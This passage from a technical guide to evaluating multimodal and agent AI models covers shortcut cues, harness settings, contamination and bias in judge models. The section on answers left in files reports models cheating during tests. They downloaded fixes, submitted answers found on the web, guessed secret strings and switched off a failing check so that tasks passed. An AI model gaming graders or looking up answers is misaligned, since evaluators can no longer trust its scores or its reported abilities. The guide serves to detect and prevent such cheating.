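A lower score could simply mean that the edits made the wrong options more plausible. To check the effect of length, Wang and colleagues measured how the edits changed which options models chose. Models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong ones 2.9 points less often. In a separate test that showed only the options, shortening the correct one made models choose it 6.8 points less often. Length therefore seems to matter, although changes in meaning may have contributed.

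These cues explain only a small part of the models' text-only success. The correct option was the longest in 21.6% of items. Even if removing that cue lowered accuracy on those items by 6.6 points, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.4 points. Text-only accuracy was 32 points above chance, so most of the advantage must come from other sources, such as the case description and general medical knowledge.

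Rewriting also needs expert checks. Medical reviewers considered 142 of 150 sampled edits valid and had minor concerns about the other eight, but judged that only 91 had clearly reduced the cue. Only 15 of the 65 images with text that revealed or strongly suggested the answer could be edited without damaging the item. Removing a tube or an implant from a scan would change the medical evidence, so Wang and colleagues prefer to drop an item if the device unintentionally reveals the answer.

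*MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps each original question and adds two more, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge needed. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. For a geometry problem about the angle between two lines in a triangle, the added questions ask how many triangles the figure contains and which general rule relates the angles. At least three annotators worked on each set of questions, and two other people checked it.

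On items from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy without images fell from 67.6% to 10.3% under this rule. If the new questions had been as easy to guess as the originals, and success on each had been independent, accuracy would still have fallen to 31%. The further drop suggests that the new questions were harder to guess. But the rule also penalises a model that reads the image correctly and makes one unrelated mistake.

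### Pairing images that reverse the answer

Asking the same question about two images with different answers makes the text useless as a guide. *NaturalBench* (2024) starts with two similar photographs and their captions. ChatGPT writes one question whose answer is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. Two people then answer each question for each image, and ChatGPT writes a replacement if they disagree or answer incorrectly. This process turned 1,200 pairs of photographs into 3,600 combinations of image, question and answer, some of them multiple-choice.

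A text-only model that always gives the same answer to a question gets one image in each yes/no pair right, so it scores 50% when each image counts separately. If it gets credit only for answering both images correctly, it scores zero, while flipping a coin for each image would score 25% on average. Scoring by pairs therefore makes dependence on the text much easier to see. Counting each image separately helps to explain why the question-only program could still score 41% on Goyal and colleagues' paired photographs.

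Pairing also protects against models that learn to answer from the text alone. In *NaturalBench*, GPT-3.5 didn't exceed chance even after training on the questions and answers without the images, although the same kind of training raised it well above chance on earlier benchmarks. The protection depends on keeping the pairs balanced, so an evaluator who deletes one image must also delete its partner.

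The main difficulty with pairing is finding suitable images. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) reduces the work by pairing items from an existing benchmark, but pairs with different questions give less protection against shortcuts because the wording can still help a model guess each answer. In medicine, the second scan must come from a patient who fits the same referral note. Some questions, such as which treatment to give after a long case history, may have no suitable second image. Pairing also does not remove shortcuts within the images, such as the chest drains often seen with a collapsed lung.

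### Choosing a method

| Method | Main cost | Items lost | What it can leave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Computer time, then a check that the mix of tasks is still right | 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written rules; 74% to 77% with B-Clean | Cues that the filtering models missed, and faulty items |
| Rewriting | Expert review of the edits | Items that nobody can edit safely | Clues in the case description, and general knowledge |
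| Adding questions | Two new questions per item | None | New questions that are also guessable |
| Pairing | A matching image for every question | Questions with no suitable second image | Shortcuts inside the images |

For a new test of image reading, pairing is usually worth the effort because it protects against shortcuts regardless of which models exist when the benchmark is built. For an existing benchmark, it makes sense to repair the obvious cues first and prune only the items that still have shortcuts. The builder should then repeat the stress test with a different model and publish scores on both the full and the reduced set.

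A team testing for collapsed lungs could pair each of its 200 positive scans with a clear scan from a similar patient and attach the same referral note to both. A model that used only the notes would then, on average, classify no more than half of the 400 scans correctly, regardless of its medical knowledge. The team would still need the original 1,000 scans to estimate how often the model raises false alarms in ordinary work.

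## Running the models and keeping the answers out of reach

Once the items are ready, the evaluator sets up the harness, which determines the prompt, the marking rule, which tools the model has, how long it can work and what happens when a run fails. A poorly designed harness can give the model access to the answers, for example by letting it search the web for the benchmark it is taking.

### How much each setting matters

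| Setting | Example of its effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | With an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models ignored a missing image in at least 90% of replies, up from an average of over 60% | *MIRAGE* |
| Option order | One shuffle changed GPT-5's accuracy by up to 5.7 points | Gu and colleagues |
| Image size | An X-ray of 2,000 × 1,500 pixels loses 60% of its pixels on older Claude models | Calculated from Anthropic's guide |
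| Video frames | Going from one frame to 32 added 13.5 points on Video-MME | *Video-Index* |
| Answer extraction | Unreadable answers made up 2% of responses, so better extraction could add at most 2 points | *MedQA-MM* |

Wording also matters for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. In more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 leading models, researchers at Princeton University found that agents often coped with a failed connection but failed when the same request was reworded. An evaluator can measure this sensitivity by running each item with three or four wordings and publishing the range of scores.

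Developers split images into patches in different ways, so two models can get different inputs from the same file. A simple check is to run a sample of items at full size, at half size, and with the relevant area enlarged. If a model scores much higher on the enlarged version, it can probably interpret the finding but can't detect it at the normal size.

Tools can have a larger effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that web access raised Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from 25.4% to 38.6%. In their own tests of another agent, search added 2 to 15 points on six medical benchmarks.

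Reasoning effort is how much a model works through a problem before it answers. According to the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, more effort generally raises scores and costs, though the size of the gain depends on the field. The guidance gives no figures, so evaluators have to test two or three effort levels on their own items. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that agents that ran longer or cost more did not consistently solve more tasks, but those agents also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't replace such tests.

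Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Even at zero, a single run isn't definitive, because how the provider batches requests can change the output. Providers can also serve the same model with a shorter input limit or with its parameters rounded to save memory. The Network advises comparing a few early results with published scores to catch a degraded copy.

If the model gets several attempts at each item, the evaluator has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on every attempt and makes three attempts per item. It scores 60% if the evaluator averages the attempts, 65% if at least two must succeed, and 94% if one success is enough.

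Evaluators also need a rule for scoring failed runs. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a search agent failed to return an answer to 121 of the 2,500 HLE questions after five tries each. If such an agent got 40% of the completed questions right, it would score 38% with the failures counted as wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* scores errors and time-outs as zero. If a provider's safety filter blocks an attempt, the company reruns it up to ten times and scores it zero if every rerun is blocked. A refusal by the model itself scores zero without a rerun. The company also publishes the share of blocked attempts, which limits how much blocking could have affected the score. For example, a 2% rate lowers it by at most 2 points. The reruns are generous, since an ordinary user may give up after the first block. Some agents switch to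 another model after a refusal, and the index scores the result as usual, so part of that score belongs to the second model.

### One benchmark under two harnesses

For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran three OpenAI models on the 731 public tasks of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, using two harnesses. Terminus-2 gives the model only a command line, and Codex is OpenAI's own coding agent.

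| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Score reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Changing the harness raised the score of nano, the smallest model, by 14.7 points, or about 107 tasks. Nano trails the full GPT-5.4 by 13.1 points under Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 under Codex, so a company deciding whether the cheaper model is good enough could reach opposite conclusions depending on the harness. Mini and nano also swap places, but by margins of only seven and ten tasks, so the swap could be chance.

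The harness can also change which company's model comes first. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% under Terminus-2, 6.2 points above GPT-5.4. In the developers' self-reported scores, GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points (57.7% to 53.4%).

CAIS did not establish why the harness matters so much. OpenAI may have trained its models to work with Codex, or smaller models may depend more on ready-made tools. Even with Codex, CAIS's scores were 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's. Different time limits, different settings or the leaks that CAIS closed before its runs could explain that difference. The benchmark's faulty tasks alone can't explain the gap between the harnesses, because both ran the same tasks.

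### The same settings or the best settings

The Network advises evaluators to always mark every model's answers in the same way, but to choose how they generate them based on what they want to learn. A hospital that has already chosen its software and prompt wants to know which model works best with them, so it should keep the settings identical for every model. A safety institute that wants to know whether a model is capable of something dangerous should look for the settings that suit that model. Experiments to find such settings are called elicitation.

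Identical settings aren't neutral, as the Terminus-2 results show, and a low score under them doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. If evaluators instead tune the settings for each model, the ranking can depend on which model they tuned most carefully, so they should give each the same number of trials and the same budget, and publish both. For a general comparison, it is worth reporting results from a common harness alongside those from each developer's own, as CAIS did for the OpenAI models.

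Tuning on the test items can add several points to a score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 200 items, and the model's true accuracy with every prompt is 74%. If chance errors were independent across prompts, the best prompt would score about 80%. The actual gain would be smaller, because different prompts tend to fail on many of the same items.

To avoid this, the Network recommends dividing the items into three separate groups:

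- two to five items for reading replies and spotting obvious problems;
- 70% to 80% of the items for tuning;
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until the settings are fixed.

The percentages are a starting point, and the best split depends on the size of the benchmark. On a benchmark of 175 items, they would leave between 35 and 53 for the final score, so a single answer would change that score by 2 or 3 percentage points. With the illustrative set of 1,000 chest X-rays, an evaluator could tune on 150 and keep 850 for the final score.

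The NIST draft, AI 800-2, also covers this stage. Smith lists its main principles as comparability between models, resemblance to real use, control of costs and safeguards against cheating. These can conflict. For example, web access may be realistic, but a model may use it to look up the answers, so the draft singles it out as an especially consequential choice.

### Answers left in the files

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. In one hacking challenge, the secret string that solved it was in a configuration file that agents could open. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair and read the fix there. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 submitting an answer from the web and one case of o3 doing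 so.

CAISI calls these cases solution contamination and distinguishes them from grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the automatic marking without doing the task. o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks this way, for example by switching off the check that had revealed the bug. The distinction matters because hiding the answers doesn't fix a weak marking rule.

Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. All 14 models tested on Cybench tried to guess at least one secret string, and none succeeded. The low success rates may not last, since these models date from 2025 or earlier and GPT-5 found online solutions more often than o3 did.

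SWE-bench Pro had a larger leak. Its task environments included each project's version history, which contained the official fix. VentureBeat attributes this finding to Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve had an interest in finding fault, but CAIS also collected examples of agents using the history to find existing fixes.

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because of this leak. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the old test and between 64 and 84 on the others. After the change, its index score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. If the index gave its three parts equal weight, as it does now, the whole rise came from replacing the 31 with about 64. The new test also had different tasks, so the change in ranking doesn't measure how many points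 other models had gained by copying.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, whose tasks are private. Agents can use the internet, but an attempt scores zero if checks find that the agent looked up the official solution.

Image benchmarks can leak answers through file names and metadata. If an X-ray is named "collapsed_lung_left_014.png", or its metadata includes the diagnosis, an agent with file access can find the answer without looking at the image.

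### Answers found by web search

Han and colleagues ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, on short factual questions from SimpleQA, and on graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They counted a question as contaminated when the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA questions.

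The contaminated questions might have been easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the full HLE score (0.034 × 15). That could still decide a close ranking, but it is much smaller than the total effect of search, which roughly tripled one agent's HLE score.

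Blocking one site doesn't remove every copy of a benchmark. The agents scored lower on HLE and SimpleQA when they could search only pages published before each benchmark's release. Some of the later pages may have repeated the questions, and others may have contained legitimate new information, so the size of the drop doesn't measure cheating.

Wang and colleagues looked for leaked answers anywhere on the web. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, so they could inspect all its searches and page visits, and had a judge model check whether the pages it read revealed the answer. The percentages for found answers in this table come from their counts.

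| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Score without search | Score with search | Accuracy where answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 97% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 98% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 95% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 74% |
| HLE, medical part | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 100% |
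| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 89% |

MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, is the worst case. The agent found the answers to 507 questions and got 481 of them right. At its usual accuracy without search, it would have got about 367 right. The extra 114 correct answers account for 5.5 of the 14.9 points that search added, or a little over a third. The share could be larger if those questions were harder than average.

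On the other benchmarks, most of the gain from search must usually have come from something other than reading the answers. Wang and colleagues estimate that HLE scores were inflated by up to 4%. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on the 77 where no benchmark-related web address came up. But the agent was found to have read the answers to only three questions, which can have added at most 2 points.

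An agent can find a test's answers online without scoring much higher. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could answer nearly all the questions without those pages. A leak on that scale still makes the test useless for measuring research skill.

Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't always prevent leakage. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no MedQA answers, but it had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

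### Cleaning, blocking and reading

Evaluators should first remove the answers from the environment. When CAIS ran SWE-bench Pro, it replaced each project's version history with a new one containing a single entry, and restored the original only for marking. It also blocked five GitHub addresses. CAIS warns that the official copies of the tasks may still expose the answers, so two evaluators running SWE-bench Pro may be running different tests.

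CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes stricter limits on web access. CAISI now runs coding evaluations entirely offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, it lets models install software and visit only a list of approved sites. This is safer than blocking specific sites, because copies of a benchmark can appear anywhere.

Working offline would defeat the purpose of a web research test. Wang and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same closed collection of sources. Private or newly written questions are another option, since their answers aren't online. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, beginning with vision-language models.

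The prompt should also state the rules. CAISI found that its old instructions for one benchmark prohibited looking up any further information about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the software's source code fair. This put models that obeyed at a disadvantage. The new instructions allow models to download the source code but not to consult published analyses of the flaw. Models can still ignore instructions, so someone has to check whether they complied.

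That check means reading transcripts, the full records of what each model received, wrote and did. If a model cheats in 1% of attempts, 50 random transcripts have only about a 40% chance of including a case, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* therefore uses language models for the first reading, giving them a list of known tricks and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI started with model reviewers that flagged too much and had people check the results. It found that giving the model reviewers the intended solution made them more reliable.

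Artificial Analysis has a judge model review every passing attempt at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in its index. An agent may install software and read manuals. It may also search for the solution, as long as it finds nothing and then works out the answer itself. This rule is sensible because the score is meant to reflect where the answer came from.

Automatic reviewers make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on Medbullets and found that it caught 83% of the leaked answers and had no false positives, so their counts may be slightly low. Reading transcripts also reveals faults that lower a score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and tools that didn't work properly.

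Isolation failed during an evaluation in July 2026, so evaluators of highly capable agents need to isolate the test environment and also monitor its boundary from outside.

### What the run record must contain

Most published scores come with too little information to check any of this. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, had two outside readers examine 41 documents, including benchmark papers, independent test reports and the system cards that developers publish with their models. They calculated their rates from the first capability score in each of the 38 documents that qualified.

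Only five documents (13%) fully reported how much effort went into getting the model's best performance. To qualify, they had to identify the harness and give at least two of its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the attempts were combined. Another 79% reported something about the effort, but not enough to qualify. Benchmark papers met the standard 21 percentage points more often than system cards. No group exceeded 21%, so practically none of the 12 system cards met it.

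It was even rarer for a document to report fully whether the model could have obtained answers during the run. Of the 21 documents where the model could have done so, only one stated a specific precaution, such as blocking web access or reviewing transcripts.

These rates are approximate. In the main part of the audit, the two readers gave the same rating for effort on only 48% of documents, mostly because they disagreed about what counted as an identified harness. One of the paper's authors settled the disputes. The audit shows that full reporting is rare, but another pair of readers might have put the rate at 8% or 20%.

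Angulo and colleagues propose accompanying each score with a short form that covers subgroup results, effort, protection against contamination, and whether others can generate fresh items. The Network adds the technical details needed to repeat a run. A combined record for the chest X-ray test, with invented entries, might look like this:

| Part of the record | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the run |
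| Items | Version 1.2 of the test; 850 scans, with separate results for each hospital and type of machine |
| Input | Full prompt; scans sent at 1,200 × 900 pixels |
| Harness | Name and exact code version |
| Effort | High reasoning setting, temperature 1, up to 8,000 tokens per reply, no tools; best of 12 prompts tried on 150 other scans |
| Attempts | Three per scan, averaged |
| Failures | 9 refusals and 4 time-outs in 2,550 attempts, all scored zero |
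| Answers within reach | No web access; file names and hidden data removed; 300 transcripts read; no outside monitoring |
| Answers in the training data | Unknown, because the developer doesn't disclose the data |
| Fresh items | Possible from later hospital records, using the published selection rules |

An evaluator may enter "unknown" if they give the reason. An outsider can't inspect a closed model's training data, but an evaluator who hasn't read the transcripts can still read them. The evaluator should keep the full transcripts and the judge model's decisions with the record, because a later reader may discover a leak that nobody knew to look for.

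## Scoring free-form and professional answers

A complete record of a run doesn't help if the answers are marked wrongly. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark because each is a single letter. Much professional work consists of reports, advice and code, which are harder to mark because good answers can differ widely. Two good replies to the same patient, for example, may have hardly a sentence in common.

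### Five ways to mark an answer

| Method | What it can mark | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Letters, numbers, short names | Almost nothing | Rejects a right answer in other words |
| Executable tests | Code and other work that a program can check | Writing and checking the tests | Rejects working code or passes incomplete code, as in both SWE-bench audits |
| Expert comparison in pairs | Anything an expert can read | Expert time for every new model | Ranks answers without showing whether any is good enough |
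| Rubric | Long answers with identifiable merits and faults | Experts write criteria for each item | Ignores merits and faults that nobody listed |
| Judge model | Any of the above | Model fees, and an expert-marked sample to check it | Repeats the same bias on every item |

A judge model can take the expert's place in comparing pairs or applying a rubric, or it can give each answer an overall mark.

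Pairwise comparison suits answers whose quality experts can recognise but can't easily itemise. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1,156 comparisons from 149 physicians, who typically took 127 seconds over each. That is about 41 hours of expert time to compare four systems, and adding a fifth would require new comparisons. An answer can also win a comparison when both answers overlook a collapsed lung. Evaluators using a rubric would mark the omission in both, and they can reuse the rubric for later models, so a rubric is usually the better choice for judging whether a model is safe enough.

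### How HealthBench turns an answer into points

OpenAI's HealthBench is a prominent example of rubric marking. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 health conversations, some generated by models and others written by people trying to make a model fail. For each conversation, physicians listed what a good reply should contain or avoid, producing 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points.

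Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a ready-to-run version of the benchmark, describes the marking. A judge model receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. This takes 10 to 20 separate decisions per conversation. The score is then

points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

A negative criterion describes a fault, so meeting it counts against a response. In an invented example, a 22-year-old man uploads a chest X-ray that shows air around his left lung. He has sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, and asks what to do. The model replies that his left lung seems to have partly collapsed and that he should rest and see his doctor on Monday. It adds that fainting would be a warning sign.

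| Criterion (illustrative) | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the collapsed left lung | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Tells him to get emergency care now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Names at least one warning sign | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Suggests that he can wait for an appointment | −9 | Yes | −9 |
| Invents a finding that isn't on the X-ray | −6 | No | 0 |

The reply earns 2 of 21 points, or 10%, although its reading of the X-ray is correct. If the judge overlooked the advice to wait, the score would rise to 11 points, or 52%.

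Criteria can also overlap, so that one mistake counts twice. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that makes a clinical assistant, give a real example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. It concerns a patient with haemophilia whose bleeding won't stop. A reply earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and loses 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The company's assistant did neither, so it missed the first 10 points, lost another 10 and ended on −3 out of 25. If it had told the user early on to call for help, the same reply would have scored 17, or 68%. A heavy penalty is reasonable here, but rubric writers should impose it deliberately.

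Evaluators differ in how they treat negative totals. If the invented reply had also mentioned a broken rib, it would have scored −4/21, or −19%. Ravichandran and colleagues raise such a score to zero, while Inspect Evals keeps it and limits only the final average to between 0 and 100%. For a model whose only other reply scored 100%, the average would be 50% under the first rule and 40% under the second.

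*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the weights by hand, without a clear reason for weighting one criterion above another or a formal link to medical evidence. Evaluators can at least recompute the scores with other plausible weights and check whether the ranking of models changes.

The choice of criteria matters as much as their weights. Inspect Evals lists a score of 13% for physicians who wrote replies without AI, compared with a baseline of 49% for two OpenAI models from April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3, taken together. The physicians' advice is unlikely to have been that much worse. They probably wrote less, and 39% of the criteria reward completeness.

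### How closely the judge agrees with physicians

HealthBench's developers checked their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, against 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Most cases had two verdicts, and a judge can match only one when the two conflict, so even an ideal judge could agree with no more than about 89% of the verdicts.

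Raw agreement also favours a lenient judge. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always said "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts. HealthBench instead uses macro F1, which gives the two verdicts equal weight. For the verdict "met", precision is how often physicians agree when the judge says "met", and recall is how often the judge says "met" when physicians do. The two combine as

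F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A judge that always outputs "met" scores 0.87 and 0, which average to 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 when it repeated the check on 3,000 cases.

HealthBench reports that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that its judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with them about as often. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 is a usable grader on average, but only for the 34 widely shared criteria tested. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied 41,180 criteria to Google's AI summaries, and 85% of them were each specific to one conversation, a kind of criterion that HealthBench's test didn't cover.

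Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to some physicians being stricter than others, so disagreements among physicians should partly cancel out over thousands of cases. A single judge that prefers long replies applies that preference every time, so the resulting errors do not cancel out in the same way.

Some of the disagreement is avoidable. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked necessary context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Filling in missing details would help only modestly, however, because this factor explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

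Changing the judge can change the results. Inspect Evals reran 250 of HealthBench's hardest conversations with the smaller GPT-4o mini as judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 2% in the original results to 20.5%, and OpenAI's o1 rose from 8% to 18%, which put Claude ahead. The rerun used a quarter of the items and may have differed in other settings, so the new judge may not account for the whole change. Still, evaluators should have both judges mark some of the same replies before comparing their scores.

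### Checking a judge before relying on it

To validate a judge, experts first mark a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their differences as they would for an answer key. The sample should include plenty of poor replies, to test whether the judge passes work that should fail. For example, if the experts mark 300 criteria as met and 100 as not met, and the judge passes 280 of the 300 and 30 of the 100, it agrees with the experts on 350 of the 400 criteria, or 87.5%.

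Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance in the same way as chance-corrected accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The experts say "met" 75% of the time and the judge 77.5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "met" on 58.1% of the criteria and "not met" on 5.6%, so the expected agreement is 63.75% and κ is 0.66. The correction for chance agreement can be much larger. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians agreed on about 75% of comparisons when ratings one step apart on a five-point scale counted as agreement. But κ, which also gave partial credit for near misses, was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities they rated and 0.09 on the fifth, how easy an answer was to verify.

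Low agreement between markers may be due to the criteria. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad principles for marking health advice with yes/no questions, and kappa between the automatic marker and six experts rose from 0.43 to 0.79. The method's own developers reported these figures, but the change is easy to try.

Agreement between experts is the natural standard for a judge, and it needs measuring separately for each model. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two groups of physicians apply the same criteria to 23 sets of replies. Macro F1 between the groups fell below 0.6 in 5% to 7% of cases for the three sets with the best agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If a judge seems unreliable on one model's answers, physicians may also find those answers hard to mark.

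A bias that determines the ranking may not show up in an overall kappa, so the next step is to break down the errors. This illustrative table divides the 100 criteria that the experts judged not met.

| Replies or criteria | Not met | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Long replies | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Replies from the judge's own model family | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| Replies from other families | 75 | 18 (24%) |
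| Criteria that need the image, judge sees it | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| The same criteria, judge doesn't see it | 40 | 11 (28%) |

If two models each fail 30% of all criteria, these error rates would give the model related to the judge about 14 undeserved points and the other model about 7. The evaluator would have to check that the related model's replies aren't simply longer. In the last two rows, the judge also does barely better with the image than without it, which is worrying because it may be marking how plausible the reply sounds. Giving it another patient's X-ray would test this, since its verdicts on these criteria should change if it is using the image.

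### Judges that favour their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. The researchers compared each answer's average rank from the seven other judges with its rank from the model that wrote it:

bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own judge

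If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is one place. The bias averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Because the comparison uses ranks for the same answer, the bias can't be explained by a model writing better answers. Leaving out the rubric didn't remove the bias, and revealing who had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places. In simulated consultations, the bias was about half as large.

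In a panel of all eight judges, a bias of this size would move an answer's average rank by only about 0.15 places, and every model would benefit by a similar amount. The risk is greatest when the only judge is also one of the models being ranked.

Yes/no criteria reduce self-preference but don't remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this partly by having judges predict whether code would pass particular tests, and then running the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. However, 97% of all its verdicts were right, so the ratio compares two kinds of rare error. On HealthBench, GPT-5 was 54% more likely to wrongly pass its own failures than other models' failures, while Llama 4 Maverick was 29% less likely to. A majority vote of five models, not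 physicians, set the reference verdicts there. The bias shifted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points, and negative criteria were especially vulnerable to it. Self-preference was clearly worst when judges compared answers in pairs.

Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from different model families was less biased than its members, and usually at least as accurate. Feng and colleagues had less success with a panel. They had three models and physicians judge the same comparisons of four systems, then measured how closely the models' rankings matched the physicians', where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average scores were 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, −0.20 for GPT-5.5 and −0.07 for the three combined. These figures are rough, because with only four systems, swapping two neighbours lowers the score from 1 to 0.67. The models usually agreed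 with physicians about which system was best.

Length affects both kinds of marker. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some judge models gave long medical answers high marks even when researchers had paired the answers with unrelated questions. In Feng and colleagues' study, every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because longer answers can contain more correct information. An evaluator can test whether length alone raises marks by adding harmless padding to a sample of answers and marking them again.

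*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that vision-language judges relied too little on the image and gave too much credit to informative answers. Such a judge could prefer a detailed description of the wrong lung to a short, correct one. Irrelevant images can also influence a verdict. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests for this by giving judges a text-only question alone, with a blank image, and with an unnecessary picture. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of having an image at all, and comparing the last two shows the effect of its content.

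### Right answers with the wrong visual reason

Even an unbiased judge can give full marks to a model that was right for a bad reason. A model that reports a collapsed lung because it detected a chest drain may miss the condition in a patient who hasn't had a drain fitted yet. A doctor who checks the evidence the model points to may also look in the wrong place. Asking the model to explain its answer isn't enough, since models can write convincing descriptions of images they never received.

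*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) is meant to measure which parts of an image a model uses. Its 1,000 images have 31,433 masks, each marking the pixels that provide the evidence for a concept such as "belt" or "sitting". Existing datasets supplied 18,038 of the masks. Automatic tools proposed the rest, and at least two of three vision-language models had to choose the same proposal. When people rated 500 of these decisions, 83% of the ratings were favourable and 13% unfavourable.

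The researchers gave 26 open models each image with a fixed caption and extracted their attention, the weights that control how much a model draws on each part of the image as it processes a word. They then checked whether the point with the most attention fell inside the mask for that word. For the best model, it did so 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random maps. On average precision, which scores the whole attention map, the best result was 31.2%, compared with 5.8% for random maps.

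These low scores don't measure how often models give right answers for wrong reasons, because the models answered no questions. The researchers wrote the captions so that every model would process the same concepts. A model can also use information from a part of the image that gets little attention at a given stage, and attention matched the masks much better in the middle of the network than near its end. Chen and colleagues chose attention over two alternatives because it matched the masks best. There is some sign that the measure is useful, since models that did well on *VIGOR* also tended to do well on tests of whether models invent things (a correlation of 0.70 across 16 models). But the measure requires access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems.

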